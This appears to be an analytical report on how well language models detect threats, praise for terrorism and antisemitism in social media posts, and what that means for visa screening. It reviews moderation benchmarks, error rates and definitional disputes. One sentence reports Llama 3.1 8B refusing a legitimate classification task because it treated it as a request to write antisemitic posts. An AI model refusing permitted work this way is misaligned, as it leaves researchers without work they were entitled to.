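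Emoji are easy to lose during data collection. Hakimi and colleagues removed 86,883 comments that consisted only of emoji, nearly one in five of those they had gathered. That was reasonable for a study of written language, but in a reply a laughing face may be the whole message. Keeping the emoji doesn't always help. One comment in the study pairs a familiar saying about taking people as they are with the word "Leitkultur", a contested German term for a dominant national culture, and an emoji that signals sarcasm. The commenter could be mocking tolerance or the demand that immigrants assimilate. Classifiers trained on labels from people, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 all gave the same wrong answer, with average confidence between 88% and 94%.

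For replies, the obvious remedy is to give the model the post being answered. Sucu and colleagues preserved the markers that separate a forum member's own words from the text being answered, which at least helps a model distinguish the two. They did not test how much this helped, and there seems to be no good measurement of how much restoring a thread improves stance labels on political posts. Adding an author's other tweets had mixed effects in tests by Beck and colleagues, but the post being answered is more directly relevant. In the case of the charity joke, it is the only evidence that the author was joking. If the friend has since deleted that post, a careful reader would have to label the reply "unclear", which many stance prompts don't allow.

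## How well do models detect threats, and do threats predict violence?

In screening, "threat" can mean violent wording, a statement that people would take as a serious warning, or a person who is going to attack someone. "I'll kill my brother if he's eaten my leftovers" is a threat only in the first sense. Tests of language models mostly measure how well they find posts that a moderator would remove, a category somewhere between the first two senses. An officer who refuses a visa on security grounds is usually worried that the applicant will attack someone, and the evidence that posts identify future attackers is much weaker than the evidence that models can find posts a moderator would remove.

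### What counts as a threat?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) sets out the American legal test for threats. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She repeatedly blocked him, but he kept opening new accounts. In some messages he imagined her coming to harm ("Staying in cyber life is going to kill you"). Others, such as "Good morning sweetheart", were alarming only because they came from a stranger.

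The Constitution does not protect a "true threat", which is a serious statement conveying that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Jokes and hyperbole don't qualify if, in context, they convey no real possibility of violence, as in the Supreme Court's example, "I am going to kill you for showing up late". Whether a statement is a true threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, regardless of what the author meant.

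To convict someone, prosecutors must also prove recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening violence. The U.S. Supreme Court added this requirement because people who fear that a court will misread them may avoid lawful speech. Colorado had convicted Counterman without having to prove any such awareness, so the Court set aside the judgment.

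A model that reads a post has only some of the evidence this test requires, because the post often doesn't show who received it or what had happened between the sender and recipient. A tool that scored each of Counterman's messages separately would probably leave many of them unflagged. The test applies to criminal punishment, so a visa officer doesn't have to meet it. It also doesn't depend on whether the speaker would have carried out the threat.

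Researchers define threats differently, so the same post can be a threat in one study and harmless in another. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, count "I am going to kill you" as a threat even if the author lives on the other side of the world. They don't count "The United States should invade Canada and kill everyone", because an ordinary user can't send an army. Moderators at Bluesky label any post that promotes violence or harm a "threat", including "advocacy of harm". That definition probably covers the sentence about Canada, as well as a post by someone from a country at war who wants their army to destroy an enemy city.

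### Seven models on Bluesky

The most direct test of threat detection is *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026). It used at least 520 posts for each of the moderator labels "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", plus 786 random posts without a label. More than 80% of the labels had appeared at least a day after the post, which suggests that people rather than software applied them. Each model received Bluesky's definition of the label and had to answer yes or no.

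| Model | Type | Posts in the threat test blocked by the provider's filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Proprietary, reasoning | 255 |
| Grok 4 | Proprietary, reasoning | 279 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary, no reasoning | 324 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary, reasoning | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open weights, reasoning | None reported |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Open weights, reasoning | None reported |
| Qwen3-30B | Open weights, reasoning | None reported |

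On posts where the human judges all agreed, the models had a specificity of 98 to 100% for threats. Sensitivity was substantially lower for every model except GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b. Across all three labels, sensitivity ranged from 72% to 98% for the proprietary models and from 81% to 97% for the open ones. These models appear to rarely mistake a harmless post for a threat but miss a fair number of real threats. The paper's abstract mistakenly reports that sensitivity for threats was higher than specificity.

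The filters make the sensitivity figures hard to interpret. Microsoft's cloud service, which supplied GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4, blocked hundreds of posts before the models could answer, and Chou and colleagues counted every blocked post as a "yes". That is reasonable for a platform that only wants to catch bad posts, but it counts the filter's detections as the model's. For example, if the test contained 520 threats, the filter blocked 324 of them and GPT-4o's reported sensitivity was 80%, GPT-4o itself would have recognised only 92 of the 196 threats it read, or 47%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the study doesn't report how many of the blocked posts were threats. The result for gpt-oss-20b is easier to trust because no filter was involved.

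The high specificity also reflects how easy the harmless posts were. Most random posts are about things like lunch, work or football, and a model can clear them without understanding hyperbole. Even a tool that makes no mistakes on 786 posts could have a true error rate as high as about 0.38%, the upper end of a 95% interval (roughly 3 divided by the number of posts). At that rate, a harmless person with 1,000 posts would have a 98% chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent.

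Chou and colleagues used only English posts and removed replies, images, links and mentions of other accounts, which left 4.3 million of the 66 million posts sampled. Many threats are presumably replies, and such a test would have excluded all of Counterman's messages because he addressed them to somebody. It is also unclear who checked the threat labels. The introduction describes two researchers annotating every post, but the methods section describes this only for the rude posts and the random ones.

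Moderators labelled 33 of those 4.3 million posts as threats, about one in 130,000. A tool with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag more than 4,000 of the same posts. The moderators certainly missed some threats, but they would have had to miss thousands for most of the tool's flags to be correct.

### Harmless posts that look dangerous

A later study shows how much the choice of harmless posts matters. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, on 4,000 Bluesky posts with their images. The test covered every kind of content that Bluesky labels, from pornography to threats, so the results aren't specific to threats. Two researchers judged each post and a third settled disagreements.

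One set contained posts by verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, another was a random sample, and a third contained posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that closely resembled posts it had. False positive rates can be calculated from the published figures. In the third set, for example, the researchers judged 346 of 1,000 posts to break the rules. GPT-5.6 caught 86% of these, about 298, with 72% precision, so it flagged about 413 posts in total. About 115 of those were false flags, or about 18% of the 654 posts that broke no rules.

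| Harmless posts from | Wrongly flagged by Gemini 3.5 | Wrongly flagged by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified organisations | 0% | 0% |
| A random sample | 1–2% | 3–4% |
| Posts resembling labelled ones | about 12% | about 18% |

The same model with the same instructions can thus have a false positive rate of zero or 18%, depending on the posts it is tested on, and a seller could honestly report either figure. An applicant who writes about war, crime or politics for a living will have many more posts of the third kind than the average user, so a rate measured on random posts will understate how often a tool wrongly flags their posts.

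On the random sample, 45% of Gemini 3.5's flags and 69% of GPT-5.6's were wrong. Fewer than 30 posts in that sample broke any rule, so these percentages are rough. The models also missed at least a third of the posts that broke a rule.

Detailed instructions helped. When Majumdar and colleagues supplied the exact scope of each label and its exceptions, models flagged roughly half as many posts as with short definitions alone. Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Llama Guard, which Meta designed to catch unsafe prompts and AI responses, flagged 15% of the organisations' harmless posts under its own rules. Shieldstral, another safety model, flagged 34% of the random posts, only 2.7% of which broke a rule. An agency that chooses such a product because of its purpose might get more false flags than it would from an ordinary chatbot.

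### Jokes, role play and kinds of violence

No published test seems to measure how often 2026 models mistake song lyrics, exaggeration or talk of war for threats. Evidence from human readers suggests that these are the hard cases. Chen and colleagues had three trained coders read each of 30,000 posts from Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and a forum for incels. At least two of the three coders judged 243 posts (0.81%) violent. The share was low even in places with a reputation for violent talk, at 1.56% on Parler and 0.73% on the incel forum, compared with 0.12% on Reddit.

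The coders disagreed about 676 posts, nearly three times as many as they jointly called violent. At least 433 of these must be posts that only one of the three coders called violent. Agreement beyond chance was moderate (kappa 0.48). Many disputes involved satire, implied threats, or hypothetical statements such as "If X happens, then people should Y". Others involved metaphors, such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate. The tourist whom border officers turned back in 2012 for planning to "destroy America" had used the same verb. If a single reader had screened these posts, whether several hundred of them were flagged would have depended on who that reader was.

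In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash, a recent model, scored how clearly the user expressed violent thoughts in each message. It also read the three preceding messages, which gave it more context than most screening tools would have. The researchers accepted only scores of 9 or 10 out of 10. The model marked 133 messages, and two reviewers confirmed 82 (62%). Role play remained difficult to separate from sincere statements, even after the researchers revised the instructions several times.

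This result is better than 62% sounds. If users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages in the logs, the model wrongly flagged only one harmless message in almost 4,000. The researchers also checked ten random messages for each kind of content they tracked, but that is far too few to show how many violent messages the model missed at such a strict threshold. Chat logs differ from social media, where people perform for an audience and may exaggerate more.

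Detecting threats requires finding violent language and then determining how the author is using it. The GermEval 2026 competition used German tweets from a right-wing extremist network and asked programs to distinguish five kinds of violent content from everything else. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning system, which took a majority vote among nine specially trained language models.

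| Category | Training tweets |
|---|---|
| No violent content | 15,901 |
| Call for violence | 197 |
| Other violent content | 130 |
| Support for violence | 102 |
| Author's own readiness for violence | 74 |
| Glorification of violence | 27 |

The winner's macro F1 score across these six categories was 0.55, though a few tweets in the rarest category, glorification, can change that average a lot. The system scored 0.90 on the simpler question of whether a tweet contained any call to action. Tweets in the five violent categories use similar words and differ mainly in what the author is trying to achieve. A visa officer would presumably treat someone who announces an attack very differently from someone who admires an old one, but the system often could not tell them apart.

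Steigerwald and colleagues also found that instructions alone worked worse than training on labelled examples. Training improved their largest model, which has 128 billion parameters, by 23 points on the violence task. They did not test the leading commercial models, which might need less training. The version that did best in their internal tests before the competition had an expected F1 of 0.66 but scored 0.51 on the hidden tweets. An agency that relied on a developer's own estimate could overestimate a model's performance in the same way.

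### A detector for terrorist attitudes

Some systems are meant to judge the person, including one that the British defence company QinetiQ built with government funding. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) reports that this system detects terrorist intentions and attitudes 97% of the time. The paper appeared online in 2025 but carries a copyright date of 2020–2021, and the method predates current language models. One program turns each statement into a list of 512 numbers that represent its meaning. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, then looks for a boundary between categories in those numbers.

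The data consists of 839 Wikiquote quotations from 48 people. Some of the people were Islamist or far-right terrorists and extremists, and others were Muslim campaigners against violence. British and European politicians stood in for the general public. Three members of the research team read the quotations without names and labelled 681 centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist.

The classifier flagged 97% of the 28 terrorist quotations, or about 27, and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, or about 41. So about 60% of its flags were wrong, even in this collection, where one quotation in 30 was terrorist. Catching all 28 would have meant wrongly flagging 10% of the others, or about 81 quotations.

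The 97% is probably too high for new speakers. Lane and colleagues divided the quotations into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested. They kept each quotation out of both sets at once but don't mention keeping each speaker's quotations together. The proportions they publish imply that only five of the 48 people counted as terrorists, and that those five supplied all but about one of the 28 quotations. With a random split, nearly every terrorist quotation in a test would have had others by the same speaker in the training data. The classifier could have learned to recognise Osama bin Laden's subjects and phrases, which would not help it with a stranger. Testing it on speakers who weren't in the training data would have shown how well it works on new people.

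The model could also use subject matter to tell the groups apart. In the team's simpler analysis of word counts, the words most typical of the terrorist quotations referred to the "twin towers" and other places that terrorists had attacked, while those most typical of the centrist politicians came from British politics. Politicians are a poor substitute for ordinary travellers, who rarely discuss either subject. Someone who posted about visiting the 9/11 memorial might look closer to the terrorists than to the politicians.

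The classifier also mistook extremist opinion for violence. With all three labels available, it labeled 43% of the extremist quotations as terrorist and only 47% as extremist. Separating terrorist quotations from all others in a single step reduced this error, but the system would then need a second detector for extremism. That detector caught 81% of extremist quotations.

Lane and colleagues track people over time by treating each statement as a noisy measurement of a "state of mind". They use a Kalman filter, a method for tracking moving objects such as aircraft from imperfect readings. It predicts where the object will be next, then corrects that prediction with each new reading. The team gave terrorist statements much more weight than mild ones, so in their demonstration on bin Laden, the estimate stayed high after his terrorist statements even though milder ones outnumbered them. If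 the classifier mistook a harmless person's joke for a terrorist statement, the same weighting would keep that person's estimate high for a long time.

The reference labels record how three readers judged a quotation. The experiment did not include people whose future was unknown or check who later attacked anyone, so the system did not predict anybody's descent into terrorism, despite the paper's title.

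### From words to acts

Many attackers reveal something of their intentions beforehand, which threat assessors call leakage. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that about 64% had told family or friends of their intention to take part in terrorism-related activity. The US Secret Service and Department of Education's *Safe School Initiative* (2002) examined 37 school attacks. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew what the attacker was thinking about or planning, but only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets.

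These findings support taking warnings seriously, especially from someone who knows the person, more than they support scanning strangers' public accounts. A screening tool can use only what the person chose to publish, whereas a friend who hears about a plan can judge the tone, ask questions and notice that the speaker has bought a gun.

Radical opinions are an even weaker guide to violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), McCauley and Moskalenko describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause to those who sympathise with it, those who justify violence for it, and those who feel personally obliged to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing to legal activists, people who break the law, and terrorists. Most people with extreme opinions never act on them. Some people join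 a violent group because of a friend, a grievance or a wish for excitement, and acquire its ideology later if at all. A model that measured opinion perfectly would therefore still make many mistakes in predicting who will act.

The same gap appears between violent art and actual violence. YouTube has removed videos of drill, a style of rap with violent lyrics, because of its supposed link to gang crime. *Violent music vs violence and music* (Kleinberg and McFarlane, 2020) compared the emotional tone of drill lyrics with police records of three kinds of violent crime in London and found no meaningful relationship. If anything, the lyrics had become more positive over time. This is evidence against a simple link between the music and the level of violence in a city. A particular lyric could still refer to a real attack, and a tool that reads only the words couldn't tell which lyrics do.

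Violence is hard to predict even for professionals with far more information than a posting history. In a structured risk assessment, an assessor scores a person on known risk factors, such as past violence, substance abuse and mental illness, often after an interview and a review of records. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) combined the results of 73 samples with 24,827 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. Of the people rated moderate or high risk by tools for predicting violence, 41% went on to commit it. The tools gave these ratings to 92% of the people who became violent, but also to 64% of those who didn't. Low-risk ratings were more reliable, as 91% of the people who received them committed no recorded violence. Violence is common in these groups, but very few travellers are attackers, so an equally good tool would be right about a much smaller share of the travellers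 it flagged.

An officer still shouldn't ignore a credible threat, because a true threat does harm even if no violence follows. The singer in the Counterman case stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her performances. A threat to kill a named person can itself justify refusing a visa to the person who made it. But that argument depends on reading the statement correctly, and it doesn't extend to people who have only used violent language or expressed extreme opinions.

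### Why attackers' old posts can't give a false positive rate

Investigators often find disturbing posts after an attack, but those posts don't show how many other people a tool would have wrongly flagged if it had searched for such posts earlier. Suppose 80 of the 100 attackers in a study had posted something violent. The rule "flag anyone who posts something violent" would have a sensitivity of 80%, but its false positive rate would be unknown because the study includes nobody who didn't attack.

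What matters is how much more common such posts are among attackers than among other people. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of attackers who posted it / share of non-attackers who posted it.

| Attackers with a violent post | Non-attackers with a violent post | Likelihood ratio | What a violent post indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | Much higher odds that the author is an attacker |
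| 80% | 40% | 2 | Twice the odds |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | Nothing |

All three rows use the same study of attackers. For comparison, the risk assessments that Fazel and colleagues reviewed had a ratio of about 1.4 (92% divided by 64%).

Hindsight probably also inflates the 80% figure. Investigators who know that someone committed an attack will search that person's accounts thoroughly and read ambiguous posts, such as "You'll all see soon," as warnings they might otherwise overlook. A fair comparison would mix attackers' posts with those of similar people who never attacked anyone, and have readers judge them without knowing which were which.

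An even better study would start before any violence had happened, record who had posted threats and who hadn't, and follow both groups for several years. It would need an enormous number of people because attacks are so rare. Like all research on warnings, it would also have trouble identifying false alarms. If the police visit a man who has posted a threat and he then does nothing, the threat will look like a false alarm in the data, whether the visit prevented an attack or he never intended one.

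## Can models tell support for terrorism or hatred from political opinion?

US officials can refuse applicants who have never threatened anybody, because immigration law bars people who endorse terrorism, and since 2025 officers have also counted "antisemitic activity" and "anti-American" views against applicants. Language models recognise antisemitic posts moderately well, if one accepts the definition of antisemitism used in the test. They seem to be much worse at recognising praise for violence, which is closer to what the law forbids.

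### The categories officers apply

The oldest rule, on terrorism, excludes anyone who "endorses or espouses terrorist activity", a phrase that the State Department's *DOS Directive on Enhanced Screening and Social Media Vetting* (2025) repeats for consular officers. According to Just Security's *How DHS's New Social Media Vetting Policies Threaten Free Speech*, the law defines "terrorist activity" to include assassination and hijacking, but neither the law nor any court has defined "endorse or espouse".

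Officials have sometimes read the phrase narrowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Foreign Affairs Manual Vol. 9 § 40.32* (2018) describes an old State Department manual that aimed the rule at people "able to influence the actions of others". The manual's example was a community leader who praised Al-Qaida after an attack and urged people not to cooperate with the police. According to Just Security, the government's Office of Legal Counsel also advised ICE that people who expressed only "abstract" support could successfully challenge the use of this rule against them.

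The categories that USCIS applies to green cards and other benefits are broader. Its April 2025 notice covers "endorsing, espousing, promoting, or supporting" antisemitic terrorism, antisemitic terrorist organisations or "other antisemitic activity". The Department of Homeland Security named Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis as examples of such terrorist organisations, according to KPBS's *U.S. says it is now monitoring immigrants' social media for antisemitism* (2025). Just Security points out that "antisemitic activity" has no legal meaning, and the notice leaves open whether a like, a repost or a tag in someone else's post counts.

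In August 2025 USCIS added anti-Americanism to the factors its officers weigh. Its *Clarifying Discretionary Factors in Certain Immigration Benefit Requests* (2025) tells officers to treat it as an "overwhelmingly negative factor" if an applicant has promoted, supported or "otherwise espoused" the opinions of an anti-American or terrorist organisation. Taken literally, this covers much more than support for violence. It would include the opinion that Israel should end its blockade of Gaza, which Hamas and many aid workers both hold.

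The policy refers officers to section 313(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act for a definition of anti-American ideology. That section denies citizenship to people who advocate overthrowing the government, according to Asian Journal's *USCIS adds anti-Americanism to immigration screening in discretionary cases*. JURIST's *US immigration officers told to scrutinize applicants for 'anti-American' views* notes that neither the policy nor the section clearly defines the term.

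JTA's *Trump administration to deny green cards to applicants with record of anti-Israel* (2026), drawing on a *New York Times* report, describes three of the examples in training materials from March 2026, which give a better idea of what the agency has in mind. One shows a crossed-out Israeli flag with the words "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine". Another is a map that replaces Israel's name with "Palestine". In the third, the author writes that Israelis should "taste what people in Gaza are tasting", which could be a wish for violence or an angry demand for empathy. Singh reported for Reuters that the department replied that such statements may "warrant closer scrutiny".

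Jacobs (2025) argues that USCIS's discretion comes directly from the law, which says the agency "may" approve many applications but doesn't require it to. But *Chapter 8* (2025) of the agency's policy manual forbids officers to use that discretion "arbitrarily, inconsistently, or in reliance on biases or assumptions". Officers will find it hard to apply terms consistently when nobody has defined those terms for them.

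Three invented posts show where the boundaries are unclear.

| Post | Category | A reading that counts against the author | A reading that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I mourn every death. But what did they expect after years of blockade?" (8 October 2023) | Endorsing terrorist activity | The attack was justified | The attack was wrong but foreseeable |
| "Zionists run this university." | Antisemitic activity | A secret Jewish group controls it | Its trustees openly support Israel |
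| "The US Constitution protects the rich. Tear it up and start again." | Anti-American ideology | Overthrow the government | Call a convention and write a new one |

In the first case, the author may not have decided what they think. Knowing more about the university might settle the second. The applicant also bears the burden of proof for most of these benefits, so an ambiguous post can hurt them even if the officer isn't sure what it means.

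### Eight models and 11,315 tweets

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models, released between July 2024 and March 2025, on English tweets from 2019 to 2023 about Jews, Israel or antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled the tweets using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition of antisemitism, which the State Department has adopted, and judged 1,953 of them (17%) antisemitic.

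The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored an F1 of 0.66 after labelling each tweet 30 times and taking the most common answer. Flagging every tweet would have scored 0.29. For an earlier version of the collection, with about 6,900 tweets, Patel and colleagues list precision and sensitivity separately and include a version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had trained for the task.

| | Llama 3.1 70B, one answer | Llama 3.1 70B, majority of 30 | GPT-3.5, trained for the task |
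|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| Specificity | 91% | 92% | 89% |
| Precision | 67% | 68% | 62% |
| F1 score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

About a third of the tweets Llama labeled antisemitic were wrongly flagged, and it missed more than a fifth of the antisemitic tweets. Voting across repeated runs hardly helped, so the model must have made mostly the same errors each time.

The 8% false positive rate applies to harmless tweets about Jews and Israel, which are harder to judge than posts about football. Someone who never mentions the subject should get far fewer false flags. But if errors were independent, a person who had written 20 harmless tweets about it would have an 81% chance of at least one false flag. Israelis, Palestinians, Jews elsewhere and journalists who cover the region would be more likely to be wrongly flagged than the average applicant.

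### What the prompts changed

Patel and colleagues first asked the models for a judgement without giving them a definition. Both Gemma models flagged far too much. When the core of the IHRA definition was added, most models performed the same or slightly worse. Adding the examples that accompany the definition helped most of them, but lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B. Telling the models to think step by step had mixed effects.

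A prompt with five guiding steps worked best. It asks the model to:

1. break the post into parts;
2. look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting;
3. decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or drawing attention to it;
4. compare the post with the IHRA definition and its examples;
5. judge whether the author's attitude towards Jews is favourable.

With majority voting, this raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When Patel and colleagues removed one step at a time, the second, third and fifth steps mattered most. Removing the fourth, which tells the model to apply the definition, may have improved most models' scores.

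This fits the finding by Mishra and colleagues that a model can ignore the definition in its prompt. The most useful steps were instructions on how to read a post, which would probably help under any definition.

Some models also did not always answer yes or no. Gemma 12B gave no valid answer in 15% of cases, often because it called a post "ambiguous" or wrote that it needed more context. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused because it treated the task as a request to write antisemitic posts. Patel and colleagues left such cases out of several comparisons, which is reasonable when ranking models.

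### The posts that all eight models got wrong

On 260 of 8,555 tweets, all eight models gave the same answer, but it differed from the human label. Two of the researchers sorted these tweets by type.

| Type of tweet | Share of the 260 |
|---|---|
| Offensive tone, language or stereotypes | 28% |
| Quotations and news reports | 25% |
| Opinions | 21% |
| Typing errors, names and off-topic posts | 8% |
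| Sarcasm | 6% |
| Religious discussion | 6% |

Most of the false flags were in the top row. The models often flagged tweets for containing an offensive word or a stereotype, regardless of how the author used it. For example, they flagged a tweet that mocked the idea that the financier George Soros "controls all Jews". They also flagged neutral or critical opinions, such as "Weapons made in Israel are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing", which Patel and colleagues say criticises Israel's actions without using an antisemitic trope.

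Some posts were wrongly flagged as antisemitic because of typing errors. "K" is next to "l" on a keyboard, and people who mistyped "likes" produced an anti-Jewish slur. The name of the baseball player Kiké Hernández caused the same mistake, so fans who were sorry to have missed his bobblehead night were flagged as antisemites. A human reviewer would clear these flags in seconds, but only if the reviewer saw the post and not just the label.

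Quotations and news reports caused most of the missed cases, and the human labels are somewhat doubtful here too. One report that the annotators marked as antisemitic said that the broadcaster France 24 had fired a Palestinian journalist for "exposing Israel's crimes". The annotators could open links and read replies, which the models couldn't. Patel and colleagues agree with the models' responses that some of the missed tweets couldn't be judged without more context.

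Running several models and comparing their answers would not have caught any of these 260 errors.

### German posts after 7 October 2023

A newer test used better labels and stronger models. For *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media following the October 7 attacks*, Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) collected 125,718 Facebook and Telegram posts from the three months before and after the Hamas attack. A student close to finishing a master's degree in antisemitism research labelled 803 of them. The student and the models used the same codebook, which split antisemitism into 26 categories and gave examples of what did and didn't belong in each.

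Gemma 4 31B did best, with a precision of 86%, a sensitivity of 80%, an F1 of 0.83 and an accuracy of 88%. A second human coder, who lacked the expert's training, agreed with the expert on about 86% of a sample of 400 posts, so the model did about as well as a careful non-specialist.

Most of the apparent improvement in precision over the English study comes from the higher share of antisemitic posts. The published figures imply that about 36% of the 803 posts were antisemitic, twice the share in the English collection, and that Gemma wrongly flagged about 7% of the rest. With the same error rates and the English share of antisemitic posts, Gemma's precision would have been about 70%, against Llama's 68%. This comparison is rough because the languages and codebooks differ.

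Wiedemann and Wehrend also tested whether telling a model who wrote a post helps. The weekly *Jüdische Allgemeine*, for example, often reports antisemitic incidents and is very unlikely to endorse them. They claim in the paper's summary that this context "drastically reduces false positives", but the gains in precision were modest. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 68% to 72% and gpt-oss-120b stayed at 74%. The newest models gained little or nothing, perhaps because they could already recognise reporting from the text. A newspaper's name is also a much better clue than a private person's name, because a model could infer only things like ethnicity or religion from the latter.

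Wiedemann and Wehrend used gpt-oss-120b to label the whole collection because it was faster. It had wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless posts among the 803 test posts. On Facebook it flagged 1,028 of 58,411 posts, fewer than 2%, so its false positive rate there must have been far below 17%. The test posts were harder because models had preselected many of them as likely cases.

The results for individual categories are the most relevant to the terrorism rule. These are gpt-oss-120b's scores by category, with the number of true cases of each in the test.

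| Category | True cases | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a boycott of Israel | 17 | 76% | 87% |
| Comparing Israel to apartheid South Africa | 23 | 65% | 88% |
| Accusing Israel of genocide | 61 | 75% | 69% |
| Threats | 6 | 83% | 29% |
| Praising, calling for or wishing for violence | 5 | 40% | 18% |

The model found two of the five posts that endorsed or called for violence and wrongly flagged about nine others. Five posts are too few for a reliable estimate, and a stronger model might do better. The two human coders also struggled with this category, where their kappa was 0.26, compared with 0.82 on accusations of genocide. An accusation of genocide usually contains the word "genocide", whereas approval of an attack can be worded in almost any way.

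### Reports of incidents

Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, gave GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.2-3B descriptions of events, such as an assault or a vandalised synagogue. Two non-profits that monitor antisemitism supplied 4,410 and 4,522 reports, all describing antisemitic incidents. To measure how often the models raise false alarms, Halevy and colleagues added real articles from college newspapers and invented reports of harmless events involving Jews.

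GPT-4o showed promise but needed substantial improvement. Definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as old conspiracy tropes, while labelled examples helped most with actions, such as assault. The detailed categories improve on a yes-or-no answer because they show a reviewer what kind of rhetoric or action the model flagged.

The task differs from screening because correctly recognising a report of an antisemitic assault reveals nothing about the views of the person who posted it. If an agency used such a tool on applicants' accounts, the tool would most often flag people who documented antisemitism.

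### The dispute over the definition

The other two studies started from the IHRA definition, which describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". The dispute over the definition is mainly about its examples, one of which is the claim that "the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor". A note before the examples exempts "criticism of Israel similar to that leveled against any other country".

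The case for the IHRA definition is that people often express hostility towards Jews through statements about Israel. For example, someone can repeat an old conspiracy theory but replace "Jews" with "Zionists". A definition limited to open hatred of Jews would not cover this. Wiedemann and Wehrend found that classic antisemitic statements and hostile statements about Israel increased together on Facebook after the attack. This fits the argument, although some of the statements about Israel are antisemitic only under the disputed definition. The definition also gives a common reference to the many governments and universities that already use it.

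Critics answer that the examples blur the line between hatred of Jews and opposition to a state's policies. A Palestinian whose family lost its home in 1948 may call Israel's founding racist because of that loss, without holding any view about Jews elsewhere. Critics also object to officials using the definition to punish speech that the US Constitution protects.

The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, a rival definition from 2021, defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". It has a separate category for criticisms of Israel that are not antisemitic in themselves, and stresses context. Halevy and colleagues avoided the dispute by keeping only types of incident that both definitions count as antisemitic. They dropped reports whose only labels were boycott activity, "demonization of Israel" or denying Jews self-determination.

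The Jerusalem Declaration is difficult to automate because it relies on context. Wiedemann and Wehrend note that many of its distinctions depend on the speaker's intent, which a post usually doesn't reveal. A research team could reasonably prefer another definition for that reason, but it would be a bad reason for an immigration agency, because intent is what separates a bigot from a critic. An agency that chose its definition for ease of automation would be deciding a political dispute on technical grounds.

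### One set of flags, two scores

The two studies based on the IHRA definition probably differ on what counts as antisemitism. Patel and colleagues counted the flag on the tweet about Israeli weapons and genocide as a false positive. The German codebook lists accusing Israel of genocide as a category of antisemitism, so the same flag would probably count as correct in the German study.

Even within one codebook, the right label may change over time. Wiedemann and Wehrend write that more and more observers see the characteristics of genocide in Gaza, but that this was probably not yet true in the months they studied, which ended in January 2024. By that reasoning, a sentence that was antisemitic in November 2023 might not be if posted two years later.

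The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are antisemitic by a broad definition, and 40 of those qualify only because they call for a boycott or use the word "apartheid". A model that follows the broad definition perfectly flags all 100.

| The same 100 flags | Scored by the broad definition | Scored by the narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
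| False positive rate | 0% | 4.3% |
| Precision | 100% | 60% |
| F1 score | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Conversely, a model that applied the narrow definition perfectly would miss 40 of the 100 cases that meet the broad definition, and its F1 would again be 0.75.

A better model can't remove these errors, because they don't come from misreading. Somebody has to decide whether "apartheid state" is a reason to refuse a person before anyone can measure how accurately a tool finds such reasons. John Armstrong, the State Department official who approved visa revocations, thought it could be. A tool that flags the phrase will look accurate to an agency that shares his view and badly biased to the agency's critics, though both will have calculated correctly.

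### Posts about Hamas and Hezbollah

None of these three studies measures whether a model can tell praise for a listed group from sympathy for civilians, news reporting or prayer. The closest category in the incident reports is "condoning terrorism", which applies to 16% of the 4,410 entries from one of the organisations. But its staff wrote each description after deciding that the incident was antisemitic, which is the hardest part of the task. The German category combines praise for violence with calls for it and has only five examples.

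These distinctions are difficult even for a reader who knows the region. Hezbollah runs clinics as well as an armed wing. If a woman writes, "The Hezbollah clinic treated my mother for free, God bless them," she doesn't endorse terrorist activity, but an officer could say that she supports a terrorist organisation. If she writes, "God have mercy on the martyrs," after an air strike, she may be mourning fighters, children or both. A model should judge the first post as favourable to Hezbollah but not as an endorsement of violence, so the prompt has to name the right target.

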